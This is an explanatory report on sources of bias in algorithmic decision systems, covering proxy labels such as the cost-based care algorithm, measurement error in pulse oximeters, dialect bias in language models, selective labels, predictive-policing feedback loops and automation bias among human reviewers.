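Suppose a hospital runs a programme of extra help for very sick patients and admits everyone whose predicted medical costs for the next year are 8,000 or more. Patients in group A cost 1,000 for each unit of need. Patients in group B have poorer access to care and get less treatment for the same illness, so they cost only 700 per unit. The model predicts every patient's costs exactly.

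| Group | Need | Predicted cost | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8,000 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 5,600 | No |
| A | 10 | 10,000 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 7,000 | No |
| B | about 11.4 | 8,000 | Yes |

A patient from group B has to be about 43% sicker than one from group A to get into the programme. If need is evenly spread from 0 to 20 in both groups, the programme admits 60% of group A and 43% of group B. Among patients with a need of at least 8, it admits everyone in group A but only 71% of group B.

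An auditor who compares the predictions with actual costs will find no errors in either group. The problem appears only when the auditor compares the predictions with need. Collecting more records would not help, because the existing ones are correct.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social science methods for doing this to computer systems. They call the unobservable quantity a "construct" and the method of turning it into numbers its "operationalisation". They argue that many unfair results come from a mismatch between the two, and that developers overlook the mismatch because they treat the construct and its measurement as the same thing.

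A measurement should be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives similar results if nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score, which depended on his pupils' test results, rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a reliable measurement can still be wrong. The hospital would get the same total each time it added up its bills, even if that total didn't measure what matters.

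Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which give the hospital seven things to check:

| Aspect of validity | Question | Check for the care programme |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do very sick patients generally have high costs? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do costs depend on anything besides need, such as access to care? |
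| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Do costs agree with a careful medical assessment? |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up other constructs? | Do costs differ between groups more than need does? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Do patients with equal costs have similar blood test results? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what experts expect of the construct? | Do costs rise where experts expect more illness? |
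| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Who loses access to extra help? |

Costs pass the face validity check, which may be why they seem a natural choice. They fail the content validity check because they reflect access to care as well as health. Developers usually test how well a model predicts labels in new records, and this test covers none of the seven aspects.

### The algorithm that predicted costs

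The invented hospital closely resembles a real one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the software, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* (Becker's Hospital Review), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

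The researchers had data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with health insurance from 2013 to 2015. The data included the software's inputs, its scores, and the patients' later health and costs. The software did not use race as an input. It automatically marked patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

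Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

Black and White patients with the same score, however, had roughly the same costs in the following year, so the software was doing what its developers had trained it to do. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder for even insured patients to get to a doctor, and that distrust or doctors' prejudice may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

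To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict, so a hospital could not achieve this result just by installing better software.

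A more realistic experiment changed only the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
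| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified. The change also made the model better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding those with high costs.

The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers worked together on a label that combined predicted health with predicted costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include such improvements in a later version.

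Healthcare Finance News quoted a reply that called the study's conclusions misleading, on the grounds that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The study gives some evidence against this. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, so doctors were correcting only a small part of the gap.

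In 2020 Milliman, another seller of such models, used the study's definition of bias to test two of its own models for Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and reported no sign of racial bias. In the final draft of TS 12791, ISO/IEC require organisations, where appropriate, to evaluate how labels that are "proxies for unobservable constructs" can have unintended effects. This is an important addition to the draft's requirement to compare correctness between groups, which a company could easily meet by treating costs as the correct answer.

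### Instruments that work less well on some people

The cost data were accurate but described the wrong quantity. A label can also describe the right quantity while the instrument measures it less accurately for one group.

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a person's blood by shining light through a part of the body, usually a finger, and measuring how much is absorbed. Melanin in darker skin also absorbs some of the light, which can distort the reading. A reading that is too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. Any model that uses such readings as features or labels inherits the error. Doctors can check the device against a blood sample from an artery, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers the gold standard.

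*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compares 34 oximeters. Eleven of them read higher, relative to the true value, in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. Yet 28 met the accuracy limit in a 2017 ISO standard, and 22 met the FDA's stricter limit from 2013. Both limits apply to the root mean square error across all participants, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. A device that read 1 point too high for 20 light-skinned people and 5 points too high for 4 dark-skinned people would have an overall error of about 2.2 points, within the FDA's limit of 3. Only one of the 34 met the criteria that the researchers expected in the FDA's next guidance.

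Doctors often judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, by counting only the interruptions that lower blood oxygen by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a November study of two large groups. The share of interruptions that met a 4% threshold was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other.

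A severity score that used heart rate instead of oxygen showed no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, it was also associated with heart disease or death, while the oxygen scores had no significant association with either. These results suggest that the oximeter caused the racial difference in oxygen scores. The evidence is indirect because heart rate is not a measure of oxygen, and Black participants' oxygen may really have fallen less often. Ali Azarbarzin, the study's first author, calls for measurements that are accurate for everyone rather than different diagnostic thresholds for different races.

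In January 2025, the FDA published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft of non-binding recommendations, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. It recommends that manufacturers test more people and, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, assess their skin colour both by eye and with an objective method. MedTech Dive points out that the draft does not cover "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

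The FDA had not finalised the draft by October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the next twelve months, which the FDA will publish if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 guidance remains in effect. It recommended testing on diverse skin tones, but only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to a study covered by Sleep Review.

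### Annotators who apply a label differently

Many labels come from annotators, who read posts or look at images and assign each one to a category. They may apply the same category differently to different groups.

Suppose two annotators label 200 social media posts as abusive or harmless. Groups A and B each wrote 100 of the posts, and 10 from each group are truly abusive. The first annotator labels every post correctly. The second, who is unfamiliar with group B's slang, gives the same labels except for 15 harmless posts from group B, which they mark as abusive. The annotators agree on all of group A's posts and 85% of group B's, so their overall agreement is 92.5%, which looks reassuring.

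ISO/IEC call this measure "inter-annotator agreement" and list it among the checks an organisation can use. It is more informative when the organisation calculates it separately for each group. However, it cannot reveal errors that the annotators share. If both annotators misunderstood group B's slang in the same way, their agreement would rise to 100% while the labels got worse. A majority vote has the same weakness if most annotators share the misunderstanding.

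The draft of TS 12791 includes other checks that can help. An organisation can mix in posts whose correct labels it already knows, and it should not assume that manual labels are of high quality. Companies that sell data should disclose the annotators' overall demographics, where they worked and under what conditions. A buyer can then at least ask whether any of them were likely to understand the slang.

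Sometimes annotators disagree because the category is disputed. People who understand every word of a joke may still differ over whether it is abusive. Jacobs and Wallach advise developers to state which understanding of a disputed construct they are measuring. However, they leave agreement between annotators out of their framework because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods.

Replacing the annotators with a language model does not remove the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable? (2025)* applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models that judge the output of other models. It links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. A model that misreads group B's slang in the same way every time would therefore be reliable but not valid as a judge.

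### If every target is a proxy

One could object that this standard is impossible to meet, because need, ability and abusiveness are never directly observable and any label for them is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies (2025)* accepts that measurement bias is inevitable. Even the count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used is imperfect, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

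But some proxies are better than others, and organisations can compare them with independent measures. Obermeyer and colleagues used both diagnosis counts and blood test results, which have different weaknesses, and found on both measures that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. If Black patients also had more undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap would be larger than the study found, so this flaw in diagnosis counts would not justify using cost as the label.

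Comparing one measure with another is useful only if they do not share the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach warn that different scores for the risk of reoffending may agree simply because they all use arrests as a measure of crime. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms (2026)* proposes a test of whether a model is predicting the wrong quantity, which can happen even if the model meets statistical criteria for fairness. A model that fails the test may need a different target, but passing does not prove that the target is right.

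Before making any comparison, an organisation has to say what the system is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was partly reasonable, because the care programme was also meant to save money. If that were its only purpose, costs would be the target and the resulting bias might not count as "unwanted" under ISO/IEC's definition, though it could still be harmful in NIST's sense. But the software's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. Schwartz and colleagues write that trustworthy AI also depends on whether a system "does what is claimed", and the cost label failed that test.

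Employers have a harder task than hospitals because job performance has no equivalent of a blood test. An employer could ask a second group of assessors to rate samples of the same work without seeing names, then compare their ratings with the supervisors'. If women did better in the anonymous ratings, the employer would have good reason to distrust its labels. If they did not, the labels could still be biased, because the assessors might share the supervisors' idea of good work.

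## Proxy variables: when other data reveal group membership

The care-programme software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied favoured White patients even though race was not one of its inputs. The bias came from the label, but a model's features can have a similar effect. Many organisations try to prevent bias by deleting protected characteristics such as ethnicity from their data, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness". This fails if the remaining data include proxy variables, which are features that carry information about a protected characteristic. (Proxy targets, by contrast, are labels.) A person's postcode, for instance, often gives some indication of their ethnicity.

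### A bank that sees only the district

Suppose 500 people from group X and 500 from group Y apply to a bank for loans. In group X, 80% live in the east of the city, and in group Y, 80% live in the west. In the past, the bank approved 40% of applicants from X and 60% from Y, whatever their district. The bank's developers remove group membership from the records and train a model to predict approval from district alone.

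| District | Applicants from X | Applicants from Y | Past approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 400 | 100 | 160 + 60 = 220 | 44% |
| West | 100 | 400 | 40 + 240 = 280 | 56% |

The district did not affect past decisions, but the model gives western applicants a higher score because more of them belong to Y. If the bank approves everyone with a score above 50%, it approves every western applicant and rejects every eastern one, so it approves 20% of X and 80% of Y. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 60, although nobody intended this and the model's inputs did not include group membership.

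The cutoff widens the approval gap by turning a modest difference in scores into an all-or-nothing decision. If the bank instead picked 44% of eastern and 56% of western applicants at random, it would approve about 46% of X and 54% of Y, a smaller gap than before.

The bank could delete the district too, but other features may still reveal an applicant's group. Suppose the bank also holds five details about each applicant, such as their phone network and favourite shop, and each detail indicates the right group for 70% of people. If the details are unrelated to one another within each group, then the group indicated by most of the five is right for about 84% of people. A model trained on these details, with the same cutoff, would approve 16% of X and 84% of Y, which is worse than the result with the district.

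In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that a model's use of proxies is virtually inevitable when a law bans a characteristic that helps predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. For example, a US law on genetic discrimination bars health insurers and employers from using genetic test results and some obvious proxies, such as family medical history. A model could still infer the results from membership of an online group, or from a combination of location, browsing and shopping data that no human reviewer would recognise as genetic information. A model with less data may lack a good substitute, as when a bank holds only three or four facts about each applicant.

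### Telling a proxy from a legitimate predictor

Deleting every feature that correlates with group membership is impractical. Income and work experience often differ between groups, but a lender has good reasons to consider them.

Prince and Schwarcz use "proxy discrimination" in a narrow sense. A neutral-looking practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful to the organisation at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are strongly linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race in this sense, even if most of the people who pay more are Black,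 because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

This suggests a test: check whether the feature still predicts the outcome within each group. Compare the bank in the example, Bank 1, with a Bank 2 whose past approvals depended on the district and not on the group:

| Past approval rate | X, east | Y, east | X, west | Y, west | All east | All west |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
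| Bank 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 44% | 56% |
| Bank 2 | 44% | 44% | 56% | 56% | 44% | 56% |

A model that uses only the district would be identical at both banks. But at Bank 1, the district predicts nothing within either group, so all its predictive value comes from revealing group membership. At Bank 2, it predicts equally well in both groups.

Prince and Schwarcz describe a correction, based on the same idea, that the economists Pope and Sydnor published in 2011. Developers first train the model with group membership as an input, so that the district gets weight only for what it adds. When they use the model, they enter the same average group value for everybody. At Bank 1 the district's weight falls to zero and every applicant scores 50%, so the bank has to find a better feature. At Bank 2 the scores stay at 44% and 56%.

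A feature can pass this test and still be suspect. In the mid-twentieth century, many US banks and insurers refused to serve mainly African American districts, a practice called redlining. This also excluded the White residents of those districts, so the records could look like Bank 2's. The district would predict past approvals within each group, but the pattern would exist because of race.

An organisation also has to examine why a feature predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that regulators demand a plausible causal explanation for the features a model relies on most. For example, if a life insurer's software analyses photos of faces, stained teeth may predict an earlier death because they can indicate smoking. It is hard to think of a similar explanation for a hairstyle. New York's financial regulator introduced a similar requirement in 2019 for life insurers that use outside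 data. This safeguard is fairly weak because a company can often invent a plausible story, but proving causation for a model with thousands of features would be extremely difficult.

The causal path also affects whether more data would help. Prince and Schwarcz give three examples:

- An employer needs tall workers but does not record height. Its model may use applicants' viewing habits to infer their sex, because men are taller on average. Recording height would remove the need for this.
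- Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, but insurers find care at the wheel hard to measure. Devices that record sudden stops can partly replace sex as a predictor.
- The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness directly, so no other fact makes it irrelevant. More data would only help a model work out who has the gene.

The remaining test is business need, meaning that the organisation needs the feature for a legitimate aim and no less harmful alternative would work. US law applies a similar test to some practices that disadvantage protected groups, though whether a given proxy is unlawful depends on the country and the type of decision. Prince and Schwarcz consider this test too easy to pass, because a proxy that helps predict the target is useful by definition.

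The test becomes stricter if the organisation must also justify the target. Bank 2 can show that an applicant's district predicts the bank's past approvals, but it needs to know who will repay. If eastern and western applicants from the same group repay equally often, the bank has no business need to use the district.

Some suspected proxies turn out to have a legitimate use. Critics of US car and home insurers say credit scores stand in for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz think the scores almost certainly disadvantage poorer and minority customers, but that much of the available evidence suggests they predict claims because they reflect how careful people are.

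### Dialect as a proxy in language models

Proxies are especially hard to remove from text, because the way people write can reveal their background. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers showed each model a tweet in either African American English or Standardized American English and asked for a judgement about the writer, without mentioning race. One set of tests used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standardized American English. The other used unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but may differ in topic.

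In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standardized American English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Courts don't sentence people based on a tweet alone, so these percentages don't estimate real outcomes, but the difference shows that dialect can influence a decision where it is irrelevant.

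Hofmann and colleagues looked for the source of the judgements by comparing them with studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The adjectives that the models associated with African American English most closely matched those chosen for African Americans in 1933, and were on average even more negative. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialect or unusual spelling could not explain the result.

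When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Developers had trained both models on human feedback, using people's ratings of answers to steer them. GPT-3.5 gave more positive answers to direct questions than GPT-3, which did not have this training, but the two models' associations with African American English did not differ significantly. Larger models processed the dialect better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

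*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) brings together some possible causes of this prejudice. African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and filters remove a disproportionate share of it. The models that score answers during human-feedback training also often rate text in this dialect lower. More training text in the dialect might help a model understand it, but Hofmann and colleagues' result for larger models suggests that understanding alone doesn't remove the prejudice.

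A test that Bai and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) looks for such hidden associations more generally. It gives a model a list of positive and negative words and asks it to assign each word to one of two groups, or to a name that suggests a group. The score is

bias = share of positive words assigned to the favoured group + share of negative words assigned to the other group − 1

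The score is 0 for an even split and 1 for a complete stereotype. A model that assigns four out of five positive words to White patients and four out of five negative words to Black patients scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to medicine in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*. Between May and July 2025 they ran it on ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two DeepSeek models, with 1,200 queries per model for each task. All ten showed bias, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Whether a model could reason step by step before answering made no significant difference. Stronger associations also predicted biased choices in a task where the model invented two patients and decided, for example, which was more likely to follow medical advice.

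This test is weaker evidence about proxies than the dialect experiments because some prompts named the group outright and it required a choice even where a sensible answer would be that neither group fits the word better. But it does show that polite answers to direct questions are a poor guide to the associations a proxy might trigger.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (May 2026) also found dialect bias, using pairs of tweets with the same intent. The bias was greater when a model judged the two tweets together than when it judged them separately, and naming the dialects increased it. Further training to equalise the judgements reduced the average gap for some traits, but did not do so consistently in side-by-side comparisons. Bai and colleagues likewise found more bias in relative decisions than in absolute ones. An employer that asks a chatbot to rank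 applicants should therefore test it on ranking, because testing it on one CV at a time may hide some of the bias.

### Why finding a proxy takes sensitive data

A bank cannot change an applicant's ethnicity and compare the results, as researchers can when they translate a tweet into another dialect. To distinguish Bank 1 from Bank 2, somebody has to know each applicant's group, and the developers deleted that information. Guessing the group from the district would not work, because if the bank assumed that everyone in the east belonged to X, it would have no western members of X to compare them with.

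Most US states forbid insurers to collect information about characteristics such as race or income, according to Prince and Schwarcz. This makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also makes unintended discrimination harder to detect. Collecting the data has risks, however. A company that measures how well a banned characteristic predicts claims may be tempted to use that characteristic. Pope and Sydnor's correction could also face a legal challenge because it takes group membership into account. Still, a US law requires most mortgage lenders to report applicants' race, gender and income, and researchers have used the published figures to uncover redlining.

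A regulator can avoid the dilemma by listing the features a company may use and banning all others. US health insurers subject to the Affordable Care Act may base premiums on only four features: the number of people covered, their area, their age and whether they smoke. This leaves little room for hidden proxies but discards most of the information that makes a model useful. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that this approach would suit most lending or hiring.

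### What EU law now permits

EU data protection law prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer needs no such exception to compare results for men and women.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could use special categories of data to detect and correct bias if they followed strict safeguards. The European Union's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception into a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and an organisation has to meet six conditions:

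- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
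- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use it to look for the kinds of bias that Article 10(2) covers. For example, a bank that buys its credit-scoring software is a deployer and holds the applicants' records, but the old exception covered only the software's provider.

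In January 2026, before the change was adopted, the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reported. The adopted text requires everyone who uses the exception to meet the strict necessity standard and the six conditions.

Article 4a allows the organisations it newly covers to look for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems can already rely on it to prepare for their own duty under Article 10(2).

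Even when a bank is permitted to collect ethnicity data, some applicants may decline to provide it, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The ban on access by other parties also seems to make it difficult to give the records to an outside auditor. As people move, a harmless feature can become a proxy, and a bank that deleted its data after correcting one bias would have to collect it again before repeating the test.

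## Bias from past decisions and from people who use the output

A bank that distrusts its past approvals can train its model on repayment records instead. But it has those records only for the people it lent to, so it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Checking the dataset will not reveal this problem, because every record may be correct. It also will not show how loan officers use the model's scores. NIST covers these two sources of bias in its categories of systemic and human-cognitive bias.

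### Outcomes that nobody records

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a past decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives two examples from government. Courts find out whether a defendant commits new offences before trial only if they release the defendant on bail. Child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they investigate.

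Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans with identical paperwork, and 60 in each group would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and judges their reliability reasonably well, but holds group B to a higher standard.

| Group | Would repay | Approved | Approved and repaid | Repayment rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| B | 60 of 100 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

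A model trained on these records would make both groups look safer than they are, especially group B. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of outcome Y for a person with features X whom a human has already chosen, rather than P(Y | X), the probability for any person with those features. If the officer had rejected everyone in group B, the bank would have no evidence about them.

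The interviews make the problem harder because the officer used information that the model didn't have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses how this complicates determining whether an algorithm would make better decisions than a person.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a partial remedy, which is to compare officers who see similar applicants but differ in strictness. Suppose a second officer approves 70 out of 100 similar applicants from group B, and 49 repay. If the 70 include everyone the strict officer would have approved, then 30 of the other 50 repaid, a rate of 60%. The bank still has no repayment data for the 30 people whom both officers would reject. It could lend to a few of them at random and accept some losses, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants to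 improve its data.

### Two districts with equal crime

Selective labels can create a feedback loop if a model's output affects which new records it is later trained on. A well-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol.

Imagine a police department with one patrol and two districts. In either district, the patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on any day. The department starts with 11 recorded crimes in district A and 9 in district B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the average result after 1,000 days if the department adds only the patrol's discoveries to its records.

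| Rule for sending the patrol | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| Half the days to each district | 61 | 59 | 51% |
| In proportion to the records | 66 | 54 | 55% |
| Always to the district with more records | 111 | 9 | 92.5% |

With equal patrols, the starting difference fades. With proportional patrols, district A gets 55% of the visits and therefore 55% of the new records, which seem to confirm the old ones. Under the last rule, the patrol never visits B, so A appears to have twelve times as much crime as B.

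*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the proportional rule mathematically. It treated the records as coloured balls in an urn. The department draws a ball to choose a district, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol discovers a crime. The 55% is only an average. In any one city, early luck moves the share up or down, but the share settles as the total grows and each new record matters less. The final share follows a beta distribution, here Beta(11, 9), so district A ends up with more than half the patrols about two times in three. A longer history does not correct the imbalance. With 1,100 and 900 starting records, A's share would almost certainly stay between 52% and 58%, although the districts have equal crime.

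Small real differences in crime have a larger effect on where patrols go. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the proportional rule eventually sends every patrol to B. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to match crime, which would send about 52% of them to B.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where police patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54% of the patrols. However, victims in some districts report fewer crimes than those elsewhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Bogotá in which simulated models predicted too few hot spots in such districts, whatever the actual crime rate.

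Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. If the patrol goes to district A 90% of the time, the department discards 90% of the crimes it discovers there and 10% of those it discovers in B. In their simulations, patrols then nearly matched true crime rates. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous.

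### Predictive policing in real cities

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) found evidence of such a loop in real data from Oakland, California. They compared drug arrests with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland.

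Lum and Isaac then used Oakland's records for each day of 2011 to test an algorithm that the company PredPol had published. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, though both groups used drugs at similar rates. When the researchers increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, its later predictions concentrated even more on those places.

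The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not involve actual PredPol predictions. PredPol objected in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The study is therefore good evidence that the mechanism can operate on real police records, but it does not measure what PredPol's customers did.

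A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. As Semsar and colleagues note, the trial did not examine long-term use. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to find areas with high crime. Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some simulations, the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, so an auditor cannot assume which group the bias will disadvantage. A department that abandoned the software but still allocated patrols by its own records would not end the loop.

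### Reviewers who follow biased advice

A police commander or recruiter can ignore the software's output, and many organisations rely on this as a safeguard. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In a survey mentioned in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

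Automation bias and selective trust can both make a reviewer less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. For example, a recruiter may accept a wrong score, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Selective trust means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and overriding it when it does not. A recruiter who does this may correct some of a model's errors but keep the ones that match a stereotype.

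In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far biased advice changes hiring decisions. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White men, two were similarly qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one group.

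The researchers invented the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, while the strong bias recommended candidates from only one group. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI advice | Probability of choosing more White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% |
| Strongly favours White candidates | 90% |
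| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Strongly favours the other group | 9% |

Choices for low-status jobs also moved towards the advice. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status made choices that were up to about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

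The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little by following the advice. The experiment shows that biased advice can sway a choice between equally good candidates, but it doesn't show that a recruiter would pass over a clearly better one. It also used simulated AI and only male candidates, and most participants had little or no hiring experience.

### When reviewers correct the model, and when they don't

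Professionals may be harder to sway with AI recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some professionals had no AI, some had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a model that favoured men and Germans. They followed both models equally, but only weakly. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time.

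This scepticism did not prevent discrimination. The professionals favoured women when they worked without AI and men when they used the discriminatory model. The fair model removed the gender gap but did not reduce the bias by nationality.

Other research suggests that online experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that suited their work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, medical experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake.

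The strongest evidence that reviewers can reduce a model's disparities comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, calculated what would have happened if the score alone had decided:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
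|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

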